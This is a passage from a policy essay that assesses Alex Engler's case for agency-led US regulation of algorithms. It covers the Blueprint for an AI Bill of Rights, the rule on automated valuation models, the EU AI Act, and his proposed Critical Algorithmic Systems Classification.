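Some agencies also fall short of more basic requirements. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). OMB had given major agencies until July 2025 to set up such boards. A technology official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026).

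*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online tally, lists 445 high-impact systems, only 16 of them with an appeal process. The rest may still be following the rules, because agencies have to answer the question about appeals only for systems in full use, and an appeal process is required only where appropriate. Even a complete set of answers would not prove compliance, because the agencies are describing themselves.

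Law enforcement's use of AI is the hardest for outsiders to check, because agencies may omit from their public inventories anything the Freedom of Information Act protects from disclosure, including some investigative techniques. They cannot withhold systems merely to hide violations or avoid embarrassment, and they must still publish the number of waivers for the systems they withhold.

Meanwhile, federal agents are using more of this technology. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had 12 AI applications in use by October 2026 (Kimery, 2026, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*). It also plans to give local police, potentially at more than a thousand agencies, a face recognition app that checks a person's immigration status (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Some local police already had access by June 2026 (Anderson,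 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). ICE must follow M-25-21 when it uses the app, but OMB cannot give orders to local police departments.

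## His case for agency rules, and how it holds up

### The "toothless" debate

On the day the Blueprint came out, Khari Johnson of WIRED called it "toothless against Big Tech", according to Common Dreams' *Biden Takes 'Important First Step' With AI Bill of Rights Blueprint* (2022). Johnson argued that the nonbinding Blueprint could change how people use algorithms only if it influenced what government agencies buy and deploy, or helped workers, parents and others ask tough questions.

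Engler did not dispute any of this. He replied on Lawfare that OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth", because enforcement would come from federal agencies, and that the critics should look there instead. He accepted that the title had invited the criticism, and said in VentureBeat's *3 things the AI Bill of Rights does* that it was hard to think of "a more spectacular legal term". Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that if OSTP had held out for a law, the work "might never have happened".

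Other critics wanted that law. Hine and Floridi (2023), in *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, argued that a bill of rights must by definition be enforceable. They thought that the Blueprint might influence the federal government, but that companies would probably ignore it without legislation. They hoped it would revive two stalled bills in Congress, on algorithmic accountability and data privacy, or inspire state laws. Illinois already had one such law, under which Facebook had paid $550 million to settle a lawsuit over face recognition. Neither federal bill passed. *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's Blueprint*, another commentary from Engler's think tank, Brookings, doubted that companies would regulate themselves when they generally profit from AI's opacity.

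The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, had the opposite worry. In *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage*, it warned against turning some of the recommendations into rules and asked for voluntary, risk-based frameworks. It also complained that OSTP's definition of automated systems was so broad that it could cover basic computing. Hine and Floridi also found the definition too broad, though they thought requiring a "meaningful" impact could narrow it.

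In March 2023 the Chamber called for a "risk-based regulatory framework", which Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* (2023) described as a departure from its usual stance. But that August, the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023) objected to calls to make the Blueprint mandatory, and the Chamber filed records requests about how the government was using it.

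### Why he wanted agencies to lead

Engler wanted each agency to write enforceable rules for its own field. His first reason was context. He told Hendrix that every serious algorithmic harm he had looked at involved both software and human decisions, and that a regulator had to address both. An agency that already oversees hiring or lending understands the human decisions in that field.

Harlan Yu of Upturn made a similar case at the Brookings event in December 2022. He described a tenant who fell behind on rent during the pandemic and later paid it all. A data broker kept selling the record of the eviction filing to landlords, who kept turning the tenant away. Yu considered this a housing problem more than an AI problem. Treating it as a housing problem brings in people who know housing and allows solutions that don't involve software.

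Engler also thought agencies would work harder on problems they had chosen themselves, especially if groups they dealt with regularly were asking for action. And by taking one problem at a time, they could hire data scientists and learn as they went, rather than apply sweeping rules to systems they did not fully understand.

This approach also spares the government the need to define AI, which the European Union was still struggling to do after more than a year of debating its AI Act.

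These are good reasons to expect better rules from agencies, but weaker reasons to expect those rules to last, because an agency's priorities and expertise can change with its leadership. The EEOC, for example, later lost many of its statisticians.

### Property valuation

Engler's best example was home appraisal. Lenders often estimate a home's worth with software called an automated valuation model, to help decide how much they can safely lend against it. If the estimate is too low, the owner may be unable to refinance or may have to sell for less. Engler wrote on Lawfare that these models make larger errors in predominantly Black neighborhoods.

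Advocacy groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, had asked the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to address unfair appraisals and pay more attention to the algorithms involved. In June 2021, the Biden administration set up a task force on Property Appraisal and Valuation Equity (PAVE), led by HUD. Its plan called for regulating valuation models, but it also covered human appraisers, including how they enter the profession and get their licenses. Engler liked that the plan treated the software as one part of a larger problem.

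The regulation followed. Six financial regulators adopted it jointly and published it on 7 August 2024, as FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) shows. HUD was not one of them. The rule covers lenders and the companies that package mortgages for investors. When they use these models, they must have policies and controls designed to:

- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates;
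- protect against manipulation of data;
- avoid conflicts of interest;
- test and review random samples;
- comply with nondiscrimination laws.

The rule only partly supports Engler's argument about motivation. Congress had ordered standards for valuation models in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, so the regulators were carrying out a mandate, and they took 14 years to do it. The regulators themselves added the fair housing standard to the statute's framework, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*. That standard is the part of the rule that best fits Engler's account of agencies responding to advocates.

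The nondiscrimination requirement is also the vaguest part of the rule. When some commenters asked how to meet it, the regulators replied that nondiscrimination law already applied to automated valuation models but gave no guidance on how to make a model comply, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Finalize Automated Valuation Model Rule* (2024).

The rule took effect on 1 October 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note*, 2025). But its fifth standard protects borrowers only as far as the laws it refers to do. A model that undervalues homes in Black neighborhoods without anyone intending it is a typical case of disparate impact, which the CFPB stopped recognizing under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 2026. Borrowers may still have a claim under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate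 impact claims under that law in 2015.

The wider effort has mostly stopped. According to Goldstein and Squires's *Fair housing advocacy* (2026), HUD disbanded the task force in 2025. The Federal Housing Finance Agency has published no annual appraisal data for years after 2023. A July 2026 housing law requires a study of whether the government should collect and publish such data.

Goldstein and Squires believe the Biden administration's work reduced biased appraisals. They point out that appraisals below the sale price were more common in minority areas, and that both undervaluation and overvaluation fell sharply in 2020 and 2021. But the task force began only in the middle of 2021, which weakens this explanation. The figures also end before the valuation model rule took effect, so they can't show whether the rule works.

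### The European alternative

The obvious alternative to Engler's approach was the EU's AI Act, which sets broadly similar rules for many uses of algorithms at once, from elevators and medical devices to hiring and mortgages. At the Brookings event, Engler said the Act was "basically guaranteed to pass" but called writing such rules an almost unsolvable problem. An algorithm can make or inform nearly any decision, so universal rules for algorithms are nearly universal rules for decisions. He also worried that the law would suddenly give regulators and standards bodies an enormous job, whereas American agencies could take on the work gradually.

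He saw a risk for companies too. LinkedIn, for instance, runs job ads in both the United States and Europe, so their rules on hiring algorithms would eventually conflict.

The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were late.

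That proposal supports Engler's worry about standards bodies. But it also shows an advantage of the European approach, because the EU has to amend a law to postpone these duties, while the CFPB and the EEOC could simply withdraw their guidance.

### When an agency does nothing

Engler acknowledged the main drawback of letting agencies choose whether to act. He told the Brookings audience that the policy is probably better if an agency wants to act, but that if it doesn't, "you get nothing". Besides the gaps in education, worker surveillance and law enforcement, he mentioned insurance, where companies use algorithms to price life and car policies. Agencies' unwillingness to act may not fully explain the gap in insurance, because states do most of the insurance regulation in the US.

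Engler could accept some missing rules as long as the government was willing to adjust its focus over time, but he wrote that law enforcement might need "more than a polite suggestion from OSTP".

Engler wanted the White House to coordinate the agencies and even out their progress. The White House could help them share knowledge, identify common problems, and put political pressure on reluctant ones. Many agencies might be struggling to hire data scientists, for example, or lack access to the corporate data they needed. He thought the Blueprint should have included a list of next steps for OSTP or the White House. He also wanted a body for AI regulation similar to the existing task force on AI research and advisory committee on AI commerce.

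Yu gave the Brookings audience a reason to think agencies needed this pressure. President Biden had ordered every agency to write a plan for addressing racial discrimination, but Yu found that only a handful of the plans released in 2022 dealt with technology at all. He concluded that agencies were not paying enough attention and needed leadership from the White House. His conclusion is in some tension with Engler's preference for letting agencies set their own priorities, although Engler also wanted pressure on agencies that lagged behind.

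### Whether the Blueprint moved agencies

In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) of Virginia Commonwealth University searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for signs of the Blueprint's influence in its first year. Only five departments mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve did work after October 2022 that fitted at least one of its principles.

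The researchers could not show that the Blueprint had caused any of this work. Some of it continued earlier projects. The Department of Health and Human Services had published a handbook on trustworthy AI in 2021, and the Energy Department had released one on AI risks two months before the Blueprint. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022, but did so to comply with Executive Order 13960. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also put agencies under new public pressure. The researchers concluded that the Blueprint's impact was "limited to non-existent", but acknowledged that a proper test would require interviews with officials.

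The study has a large gap as a check on Engler's assessment because it left out independent agencies. It did not systematically review the CFPB, the FTC or the EEOC, which were responsible for half of the areas of progress on his list. The researchers also mistakenly treated the EEOC as part of the Labor Department. They overlooked the plan to regulate valuation models when they wrote that, as far as they could tell, HUD had not focused on algorithmic bias before the Blueprint.

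The finding barely weakens Engler's main claim, because he expected agencies to act under their own powers without the Blueprint compelling them. It casts more doubt on his hope that the document would be a first step toward White House coordination. Lage and colleagues thought executive orders had probably influenced departments more than the Blueprint had, since departments have to respond to them. Even so, many agencies had neglected the orders on AI inventories and agency AI plans.

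### CASC

Some agencies want to act but lack the power. The FTC can demand data from companies without first going to court, and Engler told Hendrix that it had done so with payment services such as Venmo. He said the EEOC lacked this power and could enforce discrimination law only against employers, not against companies like HireVue that sell them hiring software. Venkatasubramanian said a Labor Department office could partly get around this by setting hiring guidelines for federal contractors.

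The barrier may be lower than Engler thought. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday to continue, on the theory that it could be liable as an agent of the employers using its tools. But the ruling came in one private lawsuit and did not give the EEOC any power to inspect software.

Engler proposed a more general solution in August 2023, in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*. Congress would pass a law giving a list of agencies two new powers. The first is the administrative subpoena, an order that an agency can issue on its own. Agencies could use it to interview an algorithm's makers and users and to obtain data, code, models and documents from them. The agencies would have to protect private data and trade secrets.

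The second power is to write binding rules for a type of algorithm by giving it a new legal label, the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification (CASC). An agency would first have to show three things:

1. **Risk of harm.** The algorithms can endanger access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services.
2. **Extent of impact.** Together, all the algorithms of this type affect a large number of people, or more than 25 percent of a specific group such as a protected class or an occupation. Engler suggested a threshold of perhaps 500,000 people but said no number was definitively correct.
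3. **Scope of authority.** The algorithms affect decisions that the agency already regulates.

The agency could then require companies to tell people about the algorithm, explain its results, let people correct their data, test for accuracy and discrimination, or offer a human alternative. It would choose only the requirements that addressed the risks it had found, and it could seek penalties and compensation. The possible requirements closely follow the Blueprint's principles, and Engler also adapted the definition of harm from it. CASC would therefore have let agencies make much of the Blueprint enforceable, one type of algorithm at a time.

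Engler named college pricing algorithms, which help set scholarship offers, as a candidate. He did not work the example through, but under his four stages it might go like this:

1. The Education Department notices how many colleges use this software and documents the practice.
2. It subpoenas the software vendors and some colleges. With their data and models, it can check whether poorer students get smaller scholarships than similar applicants, and count how many students the software affects.
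3. If the three criteria are met, the department proposes a rule and takes public comments. The final rule might require colleges to tell applicants that an algorithm helped set their offer, and vendors to test for discrimination.
4. The department uses further subpoenas to check compliance, updates the rule when the software changes, and takes violators to court if necessary.

The third criterion could be hard to meet here. Colleges set their own prices, so the department would have to argue that its existing authority, for example over federal student aid or civil rights in education, covers these decisions. Engler wrote that CASC could cover algorithms nobody currently supervises, but also that it was not meant to widen the scope of federal regulation. It is unclear whether both can be true for college pricing.

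Engler rejected a single AI regulator for such cases because it would know less about each field and would split the oversight of decisions that people and software make together.

Engler listed serious drawbacks of his own plan. Rulemaking is slow, and he cited a 2009 government review of 16 cases that took four years on average. Companies could delay rules further in court, and a new administration could drop them. The rules would always lag behind new kinds of algorithms, so he suggested adding a few basic rights that apply to all algorithms and that people could enforce by suing. Agencies would also need more money and expert staff. He thought updating every civil rights and consumer protection law would be "unquestionably" better, but perhaps politically impossible.

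The proposal would also have left his two biggest worries about the Blueprint largely in place. CASC covers commercial algorithms, so it would do little about law enforcement's use of AI except where law enforcement buys its systems from private companies. It also gives agencies a power without requiring them to use it. Engler suggested that Congress could require rules for a preselected list of algorithms, which would deal with unwilling agencies but give up the discretion he valued.

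Congress has not passed CASC or a similar law.
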